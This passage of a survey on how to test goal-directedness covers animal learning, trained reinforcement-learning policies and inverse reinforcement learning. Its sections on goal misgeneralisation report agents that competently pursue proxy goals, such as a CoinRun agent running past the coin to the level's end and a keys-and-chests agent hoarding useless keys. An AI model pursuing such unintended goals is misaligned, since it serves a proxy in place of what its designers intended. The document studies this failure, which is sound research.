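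The last stage has to be free of rewards. If pressing still produced food pellets, a rat could discover that pressing now led to something unpleasant, which could weaken the response directly. Without pellets, the rat has to combine two things it learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are bad. After moderate training, rats with the aversion press less than controls. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, concludes that such a rat has learned that pressing produces the pellet, and presses only if it currently values it.

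Experimenters can also devalue a food by letting the animal eat its fill. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* tested each mouse twice, once after 45 minutes of access to the flavour of liquid food it had earned in training and once after access to another flavour. Mice with limited training pressed less after consuming the flavour they had earned. They had consumed similar amounts of both flavours, so general fullness does not explain the difference.

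### When an action becomes a habit

Rats that have had much more training often keep pressing after the devaluation, even though they would refuse the pellet if offered it. The number of rewards needed to form this habit varies greatly. Bouton reports that about 360 rewarded presses can be enough when rats are free to press throughout long sessions. In another procedure, rats were rewarded for pressing only during a 30-second tone, and their pressing was still goal-directed after about 1,054 rewards.

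In 1985 the psychologist Anthony Dickinson argued that a habit forms when an animal presses at a steady rate and so no longer experiences that pressing more brings more food. On this account, habits do not depend on the amount of training as such. Bouton's laboratory found that the predictability of the reward matters too. In the experiment with the 30-second tone, only half of the tones had brought a reward. When every tone brought one and the total number of rewards stayed the same, the rats formed a habit. Bouton suggests that animals pay less attention to an action once its reward is fully predictable. However, when the signal was the insertion of the lever into the cage, habits formed whether or not the reward was predictable.

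Bouton reports that a habitual action can become goal-directed again, because an unexpected reward or a change of surroundings can make it sensitive to the outcome's value. The same animal may therefore press a lever out of habit in one cage and to get food in another.

Insensitivity to devaluation is also weaker evidence of habit than it may seem. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* found insensitivity in rats after 2, 8 and 31 training sessions, but sensitivity after 16. Rats can hardly have formed a well-practised habit after two sessions. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that a goal-directed action will also look like a habit if the devaluation failed. The effect of overtraining has also been hard to reproduce in people. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals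 and Habits*, report five failures to induce habits experimentally.

### Contingency degradation

A second test leaves the value of the food alone and changes what the action achieves. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, the first press in any second had a 1-in-20 chance of producing a pellet. The experimenters then began to deliver the same kind of pellet with the same probability in each second without a press. The difference that pressing made was

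P(pellet | press) − P(pellet | no press) = 0.05 − 0.05 = 0

Pellets still followed some presses, but pressing no longer made a pellet more likely. *Updating of action–outcome associations* used a similar arrangement, and rats with normal brain function pressed significantly less by the third session.

*Striatal Acetylcholine Dip-Rebound Is Induced by Direct-Pathway Neurons and Encode Action-Outcome Contingency* describes an experiment in which pressing stopped producing food, and food instead arrived at random, on average every 80 seconds. After eight days the mice pressed less but visited the food tray as often as before. This is evidence that the fall in pressing was not due to a loss of interest in the food.

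In *Hierarchical Action Control*, Balleine and Dezfouli (2019) call an action goal-directed only if it is sensitive to both its causal relation to the outcome and the outcome's value.

### Belief and desire in animal action

In 1990 the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson used two conditions to decide when an animal's action deserves an explanation in terms of beliefs and desires. *GOALIATH*, a theory of goal-directed behaviour, calls them the belief criterion and the desire criterion. The animal must show that it knows the relation between its action and the outcome, which contingency degradation tests, and that it wants the outcome, which devaluation tests.

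Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, give an example of behaviour that looks purposeful but fails to obtain food. A pigeon had learned that a small visual signal meant food, and pecked at the signal. The experimenters then withheld food on every trial in which it pecked. The signal stopped predicting food, so the pigeon stopped pecking. Food then followed the signal again, and the pecking returned. One pigeon went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. Two critics, Allen and Bekoff, had suggested that an animal in such an experiment might still believe that its approach causes food because it sometimes gets food. But the pigeon got food only when it did not peck, and getting food restored the pecking, which makes no sense if it pecked because it believed that pecking brought food.

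An animal can fail such a test and still have a goal. Heyes and Dickinson describe rats that had learned, while hungry, to work for sugar solution. Switching the rats from hunger to thirst changed how they worked only if they had previously drunk the solution while thirsty. An experimenter who didn't know this might wrongly conclude that the rats had no desire for the solution.

Allen and Bekoff also objected that beliefs and desires might cause behaviour that isn't a rational means to anything. Heyes and Dickinson replied that nobody could distinguish such behaviour from behaviour that beliefs and desires didn't cause. This is a good reason to withhold the attribution, but it doesn't show that the animal lacks those states. Heyes and Dickinson also argue that well-adapted behaviour is not enough to justify the attribution, because evolution can make a mindless response look rational in an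 animal's natural surroundings. Training can do the same for a network, so tests have to use situations unlike those in which the agent learned.

### Testing a trained policy

Changing the reward alone does not devalue the cheese for the maze network, because the network never receives the reward as an input, its parameters stay fixed while it runs, and it has no memory. It would keep going to the cheese, but only because it could not detect the change. A rat would also keep pressing for pellets if it had not tasted them since the experimenter spoiled them.

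A fairer test would need a further stage of training. Engineers could put the mouse next to the cheese in tiny rooms, penalise the network whenever the mouse stepped onto the cheese, and then return the network to full mazes with its parameters fixed. If the mouse turned away from the cheese at distant forks, its choice of route would seem to depend on the cheese's value. A control network could receive the same penalty for stepping onto a different object. The comparison with rats would still be imperfect, because a rat learns its aversion by eating and is tested on lever pressing, whereas the network would be penalised for moving towards cheese, which is also the action being tested.

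Researchers have run devaluation tests on simulated agents. In *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, an agent earned a reward of 1 by pressing a lever and then entering a food tray, and the experimenters later changed this reward to −1. According to *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals*, researchers treat reproducing the animal results as a key check on such models. The designers of these models build in both a habitual and a goal-directed process, so the models' success is evidence about rats and people but doesn't show what a network like the one in the maze would do. Langosco and colleagues and Mini and colleagues moved or removed the cheese, which doesn't test how the network responds to a change in the cheese's value.

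There is better evidence that the network adjusts when reaching the corner requires different means. Every maze has different walls, and the only route there may lead left or down for a while. A fixed tendency to go up and right would leave the mouse stuck in dead ends, yet the network solves mazes it has never seen. It can adjust to new walls because they appear in the image, but it could not adjust if someone swapped the effects of its "up" and "down" moves, because no single image would reveal the swap.

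### Capable pursuit of the wrong outcome

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the one it was trained to pursue. Langosco and colleagues defined this formally using Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agent and device hypotheses. Under this definition, a policy misgeneralises if it earns little reward in the new situation and the agent hypotheses still predict its behaviour better than the device hypotheses.

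An experiment in a small grid tested the definition. One policy was still competent but went to the wrong place, reliably reaching the spot where the target had been during training. Its negative log probability was 14.1 under the agent hypotheses and 30 under the device hypotheses, so by this standard it was almost certainly an agent. Another policy, which had memorised a single route and moved at random elsewhere, had lost its competence. Its figures were 72 and 69, which gave it only about a 7% probability of being an agent.

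Langosco and colleagues' best-known experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) replicated the failure and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to reach them anywhere. Varying the target's position within a 5 by 5 region did not have this effect on the maze network, so how much variety is enough depends on the task.

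Each level ended at a wall, so the agent might have been heading for the wall or just moving right. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent went straight through in all 114 runs in which it reached the wall. Training also used a critic, which estimates future reward and helps to adjust the policy. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to them. The policy and the critic had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, so a goal inferred from one may not apply to the other.

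Their game of keys and chests comes closer to a test of value. Opening a chest earned a reward and used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half of the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it then spent the rest of the run trying to reach the pictures of keys that showed how many it was carrying. An agent that wanted keys only for opening chests would have stopped collecting them once it had enough. This one may have wanted keys for their own sake or collected them from habit, and the experiment does not show which.

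### Failure through incapacity

An agent may also miss an outcome because it is unable to reach it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore measure how fully an agent uses the abilities it has:

GD = (R_actual − R_random) / (R_capable − R_random)

R_actual is the agent's average result, R_random is the result of acting at random, and R_capable is the best result that its abilities would allow. In one task, a language model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using measurements that were slightly wrong each time. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, the model's measuring skill would allow 17 cm, and its towers average 16 cm. Its score is (16 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.5. A model that measures badly but makes full use of its skill scores 1 even if its towers are not the tallest.

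Everitt and colleagues estimated each ability from a separate, simpler task. Most of the models they tested in early 2025 estimated a block's height reasonably well when that was the whole task, but much worse as part of building a tower, often because they took too few measurements. Lack of ability therefore only partly explains their poor towers. The method assumes that a model uses its full ability on the simpler task. If it doesn't, the method will underestimate its ability and overestimate its goal-directedness.

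Reaching a target can also be misleading evidence of a goal. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used mazes so small that even an agent moving at random usually reached a target before time ran out. It plotted preferences and capabilities together because goal misgeneralisation concerns how the two interact. In some mazes, the mouse agent that Mini and colleagues studied reached neither the cheese nor the corner. Before concluding that the agent was not pursuing the cheese there, one would want to know how often it completes equally long and winding routes when the cheese is in its usual region.

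### Training against the proxy

An observer may be unsure which goal a policy has, but an engineer can try to design training so that pursuing the wrong goal lowers the policy's return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain why ordinary training may not lower it enough. Suppose 1% of the training mazes have the cheese away from the corner, and returns run from 0 to 1. A policy that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. If training stops within 0.01 of the best possible return, it may well leave such a policy in place.

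Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose minimising the worst expected regret instead. Regret is the difference between the return a policy gets and the best possible return in the same maze. An adversary chooses the mazes with the highest regret. If the policy ignores the cheese, these are mazes where the cheese is far from the corner. They prove that if a policy's worst expected regret is within ε of the minimum, its average return is within ε of the best possible on any mixture of mazes from the same space.

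The experimental results fell short of the theorem. In their own version of the corner task, and in keys and chests, ordinary training misgeneralised until about 10% of the training mazes separated the two goals. In a third task, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1% was enough. The regret-based methods all succeeded at 1% in the corner task. The most advanced one worked at every proportion tested above zero, down to one in 100,000, if it was given the best possible return for each maze. When it had to estimate that return from earlier runs, it did worse than ordinary training in keys and chests, because high returns were so rare there that its estimates were too low.

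The guarantee applies only to returns in mazes the designers can generate, so a policy that had learned a suitable habit for every such maze would also satisfy it.

### What predicts whether the mouse reaches the cheese

Mini and colleagues sampled 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 runs in which the routes to the cheese and the corner divide and the cheese lies outside the top-right 5 by 5 region. Always predicting that the mouse reaches the cheese is right 71.4% of the time. They then used three distances to predict whether it would, using logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. The table gives the accuracy with all three distances and with each one left out.

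| Distances used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (always predict cheese) | 71.4% |
| All three | 82.4% |
| Without the straight-line distance from cheese to corner | 75.9% |
| Without the number of steps from fork to cheese | 81.9% |
| Without the straight-line distance from fork to cheese | 81.7% |

Greater distances made the mouse less likely to reach the cheese, and the directions of these effects stayed the same across 2,000 random divisions of the data. Using the three distances as predictors reduced prediction errors by a little over a third. Across 13 networks trained with different cheese regions, the cheese's distance from the corner and the number of steps from the fork always affected the outcome in the same direction. The straight-line distance from the fork was less consistent, with no effect in three networks and the opposite effect in one.

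Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals depending on the context. The statistics show that its choice is not random, but a device that responds to features of the image would also be predictable from those features. If straight-line distance influences the choice, that is slight evidence against planning, since the mouse cannot walk through walls and only the number of steps affects its discounted reward.

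Suppose the network did want both outcomes and weighed them as a discounting agent would. With values V_cheese and V_corner, and d_cheese and d_corner steps to each, it would choose the cheese when

γ^(d_cheese) V_cheese > γ^(d_corner) V_corner

If the agent were simply trading off the cheese against the corner, it should choose the cheese more often when the corner was further away. But the distance from the fork to the corner, used alone, predicted the result no better than always guessing cheese. This is evidence against a simple trade-off, though an effect might still appear with the other distances held fixed. The results fit more easily with a default route towards the corner and a response to cheese that weakens as the cheese gets further from where it lay in training. One could call that a conditional goal, but calling it a goal in the psychologists' full sense would also require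 evidence that the response depends on the cheese's value.

### Combining goals and combining behaviours

Abel and Ho distinguish a goal's syntax, the form that represents it, from its semantics, the preference over policies that it expresses. This gives a way to ask whether "two goals" and "one conditional goal" are really different hypotheses, because different forms can have the same meaning. For example, an engineer can add a bonus to the reward for every move towards the cheese without changing which policies are best, as long as every move away carries a matching penalty. Without the penalty, the best policy might be to walk back and forth collecting bonuses.

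Some preferences cannot be expressed as a reward that depends only on the present situation. Abel and Ho cite a proof that there are sets of acceptable policies that no such reward can pick out, because it ignores history. Suppose a mouse comes to a fork, then reaches the same second fork whichever way it turns, and someone wants it to turn the same way at both. Left-left and right-right would each have to score higher than left-right and right-left. But each pair contains one left and one right turn at each fork, so the two pairs have the same total reward, and it is impossible for both policies in the first pair to score higher than both in the second.

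If "two goals" and "one conditional goal" rank all policies alike, they differ only in syntax, and we cannot tell them apart from choices in the maze. They may still differ in how they combine with something new. Abel and Ho imagine a rat that wants a big cheese and a small blue one, and on another occasion the big cheese and a small pink one. The best route for each goal curves to a different side. Averaging the two routes takes the rat straight to the big cheese and misses both small ones, whereas a rat that combined the goals would collect all three. A blend of two goal-directed behaviours may therefore serve neither goal well.

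A similar test for the maze network would put the corner and the cheese on short branches near each other. Reaching the cheese ends the run, so an agent that wanted both would go to the corner first and then to the cheese. The present network could not reliably do this even if it had both goals. When the mouse returned from the corner to the fork, the network would receive the same image as on the first arrival, and it has no memory of the visit to the corner. Failure on this test could be evidence against two goals only in a network trained with memory.

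## Working backwards from behaviour to goals and beliefs

Devaluing a food or moving the cheese tests for a goal that the experimenter already has in mind. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and searches a range of possible reward functions for those that would explain it, reversing ordinary reinforcement learning, which derives a policy from a reward. Economists have worked on the same problem since the 1980s as "dynamic discrete choice". Rawat and Rust (2026) show in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the two fields have arrived at nearly the same mathematics.

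### From choices to a reward

The observer needs a record of the agent's actions and a model of the environment, which lists the states and actions and gives p(s′|s,a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The observer also needs a set of candidate reward functions and a planner, the assumed procedure that turns a reward function into a policy.

The simplest planner always takes a best action, but then one slip by the agent rules out its true reward. Most methods therefore assume that the agent is noisily rational, meaning that it takes better actions more often than worse ones. The usual formula is the softmax rule, also called the Boltzmann rule:

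π(a|s) = e^(βQ(s,a)) / Σ_a′ e^(βQ(s,a′))

Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s, which is the immediate reward plus the discounted value the agent can expect afterwards. β stands for competence, as in the MEG score, and when β = 0 the agent chooses at random.

For each candidate reward, the observer works out the Q values, uses them to find the probability of each recorded action, and multiplies these probabilities. The product is the likelihood of the behaviour under that reward. The observer can then pick the reward with the highest likelihood, or use Bayes' rule to assign a probability to each candidate.

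Suppose a mouse comes to four forks, each with one branch to the cheese and one to the corner, and takes the corner branch three times. One candidate reward gives 1 for the cheese and 0 for the corner, and the other does the reverse. To keep the arithmetic short, ignore discounting and treat each turn as final. With β = 2, a turn to the corner has probability e²/(e² + 1) = 0.881 under the corner reward and 0.119 under the cheese reward. The likelihoods of the whole record are

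corner reward: 0.881³ × 0.119 ≈ 0.081
cheese reward: 0.119³ × 0.881 ≈ 0.0015

An observer who began with no preference between the two should now be 98% confident in the corner reward. Every turn to the corner multiplies the odds by e^β and every turn to the cheese divides them by e^β, so this record always gives odds of e^(2β). The conclusion depends heavily on the β that the observer assumed:

| Assumed β | Probability of the corner reward |
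|---|---|
| 2 | 98% |
| 0.5 | 73% |
| 0 | 50% |
| −2 | 2% |

In the last row, the observer assumes that the mouse tends to choose what it values least.

The method works well for predicting people in familiar settings. Rawat and Rust describe a study of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh in which the model correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes not used to fit it. They also describe a model of route preferences that Google fitted to 110 million trips. But good predictions on the same roads don't show that the fitted reward is what the drivers want, because other rewards may predict the same routes.

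### Rewards that predict the same choices

Like a teleo-environment where success never occurs, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number leaves the best policies unchanged, and so does adding a constant to every step, provided that all runs last equally long. (In the maze, where reaching the cheese ends the run, a large enough constant would make it worth the mouse's while to dawdle.)

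If we model an agent as a noisy planner, we can't separate the scale of its reward from its competence by watching its behaviour. Suppose a mouse takes the corner branch three times in four. We can infer only the product of β, which measures how reliably the mouse chooses the more valuable branch, and the difference in value between the branches. That product is ln 3, or about 1.1. A mouse that cares a great deal about the corner but chooses carelessly could behave the same way as one that cares a little and chooses carefully.

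A larger family of equivalent rewards comes from potential shaping. Take any function h that gives a number to each state, and define

r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) h(s′) − h(s)

Along a route through states s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the added terms are −h(s₀) + γh(s₁), then −γh(s₁) + γ²h(s₂), and so on. Everything cancels except −h(s₀), which depends only on where the agent starts, so the new reward ranks all policies exactly as the old one did. The bonus for moves towards the cheese, with its matching penalty, is a special case.

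One member of this family is the made-up goal of doing whatever the agent already does. Rawat and Rust point out that the reward log π(a|s) always fits a noisily rational agent perfectly (with β set to 1). It equals the agent's true reward plus a shaping term in which h is the value of each state. As long as the environment stays the same, no amount of observed behaviour can distinguish the true reward from this one.

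The two rewards would lead to different behaviour if the environment changed. Suppose someone swaps the effects of "up" and "down" in a maze and the agent learns of the swap. An agent that wants the cheese will now press the opposite buttons, whereas one that wants to make its usual moves will press the same buttons as before. Rawat and Rust tested a simulated four-legged ant after disabling two of its legs. One method had mixed the reward with the original way of moving, and its policy failed completely. A method that separated the reward from the shaping term let the ant develop a new, crawling gait.

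In a maze with 100 squares and five actions, a policy has 400 free numbers, because the five probabilities in each square must add up to 1. A reward for each action in each square has 500, so 100 remain undetermined even if the observer knows everything else. Economists often fix these 100 numbers by assuming that they know the reward of one action in every state, for instance that doing nothing is worth zero. If that assumption is wrong, the model still fits the observed behaviour perfectly but may mispredict what the agent will do elsewhere. Changing the planner doesn't solve the problem either. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) lists several planners in common use, and under every one of them, more than one reward fits the policy even when the observer knows it exactly.

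### Learning more from new environments

A shaping term that cancels in one environment generally doesn't cancel in another, because it depends on the transition probabilities p(s′|s,a). Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that two environments can be enough to identify a reward up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different effects in them.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied how to choose the environments in which to observe an agent. Their algorithm first observes the agent in each available environment. It then repeatedly picks the one where the agent's choices would be most sensitive to the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. In their experiments, the algorithm needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn an equally transferable reward.

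The algorithm assumes that the observer knows β and that the agent behaves as well as β allows in every environment, but a network with fixed parameters may not behave that well. The maze network could not adjust to swapped controls, so an observer who swapped them and used inverse reinforcement learning would wrongly conclude that it likes pressing certain buttons. Changing the walls instead would be fairer.

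If no further environments are available, the observer can keep the whole set of rewards that fit the agent's behaviour, called the feasible set. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) find the largest loss that each possible decision could cause under any reward in the set, then choose the decision for which that loss is smallest. Suppose an engineer wants to know how much an agent prefers one route to another, and the difference in reward ranges from −1 to 3 across the feasible set. The safest estimate is 1, which may be wrong by up to 2. If the engineer cannot tolerate an error of 2, the recorded behaviour isn't enough.

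Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, narrow the set of feasible rewards by combining observations of several imperfect agents that share a reward. The observer specifies how far each agent may fall short of optimal performance and rules out every reward under which an agent would fall short by more. Under suitable conditions, the remaining set can be close to the one an optimal agent would give, even if none of the observed agents is nearly optimal. But the method can never rule out a reward that is the same everywhere, because all behaviour is optimal under it. The observer must also know the limits on the agents' performance in advance and cannot get them from behaviour alone.

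### When the planner is unknown

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer can infer without assuming anything about how well the agent plans. They supposed that the observer already knows the environment and the agent's entire policy, so watching the agent for longer would reveal nothing new. A planner p can be any function from rewards to policies, and a planner p and reward R together fit the agent's policy π if p(R) = π.

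For every policy π and every reward, there is a planner that produces π when given that reward. This is true because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce π. So without restrictions on the planner, behaviour rules out no reward.

The table shows four of the easily described pairs that fit a policy taking the shortest route to the corner.

| Planner | Reward | What it attributes to the agent |
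|---|---|---|
| Plans well | Reaching the corner is good | It wants the corner and succeeds |
| Plans as badly as possible | Reaching the corner is bad | It wants to avoid the corner and fails |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action that π takes, 0 for others | It wants to act exactly as it does |
| Always produces π | 0 everywhere | It wants nothing |

The second row works for any pair. If p is a planner, define its opposite, −p, as the planner that treats every reward as if it were the negative of that reward, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

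−p(−R) = p(R) = π

and the opposite planner with the opposite reward produces exactly the same behaviour.

New environments can remove some of the ambiguity due to shaping, but not this ambiguity, because all four constructions also work for a policy that covers more environments. A helper therefore cannot limit the damage from guessing the agent's reward wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that whatever policy the helper follows, its regret for some reward is at least half of the largest possible.

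### Why simplicity does not settle it

Preferring the simplest pair of planner and reward that fits the behaviour does not reliably select a sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Given any pair that fits, a program can apply the planner to the reward to obtain the policy π. A few more instructions then turn π into the pair "always produce π, with zero reward" or the pair "reward whatever π does". These two pairs are therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that fits. Reversing both the planner and the reward also takes only a few instructions, so a sensible pair and its opposite are about equally complex.

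The argument depends somewhat on the programming language, since one could invent a language in which the right pair has the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that basic operations, such as reversing a sign or finding a maximum, have short programs.

They also conjecture that for people, the sensible pair is much more complex than the others, because it would have to specify every human bias in detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgements about which choices are rational also vary between cultures, and even in one person over time. This part of the argument is informal and may not apply to a small network, though the proof about the other pairs does.

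Orseau and colleagues found that simplicity gives little weight to the goal "do exactly what this system does". Their finding is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's because the two papers treat the planner differently. Orseau and colleagues assumed that every agent chooses a best move with some fixed probability. Given that planner, a short goal such as "reach the magenta balloon" can receive more weight than a long list of moves. Armstrong and Mindermann let the planner vary and require an exact fit to the whole policy. If a short goal and a sensible planner together generate the policy, then the policy has a short description, and so do the pairs built from it. Orseau and colleagues' assumption about the planner excluded these pairs before simplicity was applied.

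The opposite pair may not be a real alternative, just as engineers who say that a system minimises a cost may be describing the same thing as those who say that it maximises a reward. If "reward" just means whatever the planner tends to increase, an agent that reliably pursues what it dislikes is impossible by definition. This is close to Dennett's view that attributing desires already involves treating the system as rational. The definition is a reasonable answer to the extreme case, but it doesn't help with ordinary irrationality. For example, it doesn't settle whether a person who missed a train planned badly or didn't want to catch it.

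### Assumptions about the planner

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely, or about what counts as approximately rational behaviour. Observation alone cannot justify these assumptions. People often agree about what others want and where they go wrong, so they must share assumptions of this kind.

The devaluation experiments with rats also rely on an assumption about what animals want and how they act on it. A rat that presses a lever less after its food pellets have made it ill appears to want the pellets less. But it would also press less if it had come to like them more and systematically chose what it liked least. Nobody takes this possibility seriously, because we assume that animals dislike being ill and act accordingly. That assumption is very safe for rats, but we have no comparable one for a newly trained network.

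An observer who assumes the wrong planner can infer the wrong reward. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) examines exactly which errors each standard planner can tolerate. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, summarise the result as showing that a wrong planner almost always leads to a wrong reward. For example, an observer who assumes the softmax rule can be sure of finding the right optimal behaviour only if the agent takes optimal actions most often. Another study found that when actions vary continuously, even a tiny error in the planner can produce an almost arbitrarily large error in the reward.

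Schwarzer and colleagues avoid choosing a planner by training a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using examples whose rewards are known. The network can work even when the behaviour is very poor, as long as new examples come from the same kind of agent. One could try this on trained policies by training thousands of them on different rewards and using those rewards as labels. But the system would then learn to identify what a policy was trained for, which the engineer already knows, and the maze network shows that a policy may pursue something else.

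The agent may also still be learning while the observer watches, so that some of its choices reflect ignorance. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), what the observer can infer depends on how the agent learns. If the observer knows only that the agent's average shortfall from the best choice shrinks to zero, the observer can identify the best action but cannot reliably learn how much worse the others are, because the agent might abandon a slightly worse option just as quickly as a terrible one. If instead the agent's choices settle into the softmax rule, it keeps taking worse actions at rates that depend on their value. The observer can then recover the rewards from the long-run frequency of each action, given β and a fixed total for the rewards.

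Researchers who apply these methods to animals have to restrict the possible reward functions heavily. *MA-UITD* (2026) studied pairs of mice that had to go to the same place to obtain a reward. A mouse's reward function might depend on anything in the task, so the study allowed it to depend only on the two animals' positions and the distance between them. It found that closeness was more rewarding for mice that followed than for mice that led, but this holds only if the real reward function depends on those variables.

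Brain recordings can provide an independent check. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) inferred rewards from the movements of mice exploring freely and compared them with recorded levels of dopamine, a chemical whose release is related to reward. The correlation was around 0.3, which accounts for only about 9% of the variation but is still some evidence that the inferred rewards correspond to something in the animal.

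### How beliefs and desires trade off

The methods so far mostly assume that the agent has correct beliefs about its environment. Without this assumption, the observer can explain the same behaviour with different combinations of beliefs and desires, as with the teleo-environments. An animal that turns left at a fork may want food and expect it on the left, or it may want to avoid food and expect it on the right.

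Let u be the value of reaching the food and p the animal's probability that it is on the left. If the food must be on one side or the other, going left is worth pu and going right is worth (1 − p)u. The difference is

Q(left) − Q(right) = (2p − 1)u

An animal with p = 0.9 and u = 1 has a difference of 0.8. So does one with p = 0.1 and u = −1, which dislikes food and thinks it is on the right, and one with p = 0.6 and u = 4, which wants the food badly but is very unsure where it is. Under the softmax rule, all three turn left equally often.

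An observer who knows either the belief or the desire can use this formula to calculate the other. Showing the animal the food on the left brings p close to 1, so its next choice reveals whether u is positive. Rawat and Rust describe a study that worked in the other direction, inferring professional tennis players' beliefs about where to serve. The researchers could assume that the players wanted to win the game, and they also restricted the form the players' beliefs could take.

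### The food-truck experiment

People routinely infer someone's beliefs and desires together from the way that person moves. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* that people do this by inverse planning. On this account, an observer has a model of how a rational agent perceives, forms beliefs and acts, and uses Bayes' rule to reason backwards from actions to the mental states that would have produced them.

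In the main example, a hungry student leaves his office to find lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks sometimes come to campus, which has only two parking spots for them. The student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. Participants concluded that he wanted Mexican food most and Lebanese least, and that he had probably expected the Mexican truck to be in the far spot. They attributed to him a desire for something that wasn't there and a false belief about where it was.

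Each stage of the walk rules out some explanations. Walking takes effort, so the student must have hoped to find something better than Korean food behind the building. Once he sees the Lebanese truck, he knows what is there, so turning back shows that he prefers Korean food to Lebanese. He must therefore have been hoping for the Mexican truck. A single turn at a fork could not support this inference, because the agent would not have made a choice after seeing what was there.

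The model puts this reasoning into a formula. For a single action A,

Pr(B₀, B₁, D, P, S | A) ∝ Pr(A | B₁, D) × Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) × Pr(P | S) × Pr(B₀, D, S)

S is the situation, P is what the agent sees, B₀ and B₁ are its beliefs before and after seeing it, and D is its desires. From left to right, the factors on the right-hand side describe how the agent acts on its beliefs and desires, how it updates its beliefs, what it can see from where it stands, and what the observer thought likely beforehand. The model assumes that the agent follows the softmax rule, receives a small penalty for each step, and keeps the same desires throughout an episode.

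Sixteen participants watched short animations in which a triangle represented the student. They rated how much he wanted each kind of food and what he had first believed about the far spot. Baker and colleagues created 78 scenarios by varying the trucks, the buildings, the starting point and the path, and analysed the 73 in which a rational agent could have taken the path shown. They compared their model with three others. In one, the agent always knew where the trucks were. In another, walking took no effort. The third used only cues from the agent's motion, such as movement towards a truck. The table shows each model's correlation with the participants' average ratings across the 73 scenarios.

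| Model | Desires | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full inverse planning | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Agent always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Motion cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 |

Removing either false beliefs or the effort of walking from the model made it worse at predicting ratings of both desires and beliefs, which supports the view that people infer the two together. The motion-cue model predicted belief ratings about as well as the full model, but it used ten weights fitted to the participants' answers, and most of its predictions fell into two clusters. The full model predicted desire ratings well almost entirely because it captured differences between seven broad types of scenario. Within each type, its predictions about desires had no detectable relation to the ratings.

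In a second experiment, participants knew which food the agent preferred and had to infer from its search where three food carts were, which they could not see. Knowing the agent's desires made it possible to infer what it had seen, and from that where the carts were. Across 19 scenarios, the full model's predictions correlated with participants' judgements at 0.91, compared with 0.63 for the best rival model.

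Both experiments tested how people attribute mental states, but not whether the attributions were true. The triangle had no beliefs or desires, and the experimenters had chosen its paths. If people saw the maze network's mouse walk past the cheese, they might well agree about what it wanted, and inverse planning might predict their answers closely. These results would be evidence about how people interpret the mouse's behaviour, but wouldn't establish that the network had the goal they attributed to it.

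### Recovering beliefs and rewards together

To test whether inferred beliefs are correct, researchers need an agent whose beliefs they already know. In *Inverse Rational Control*, Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018) simulated one, a forager that moved between two boxes in which food appeared and disappeared at random. Coloured lights gave it unreliable clues about the food. Food earned a reward of 1, pressing a button to open a box subtracted 0.3, and each step of travel subtracted 0.2. The forager had false beliefs about how quickly the food came and went, but otherwise acted almost optimally.

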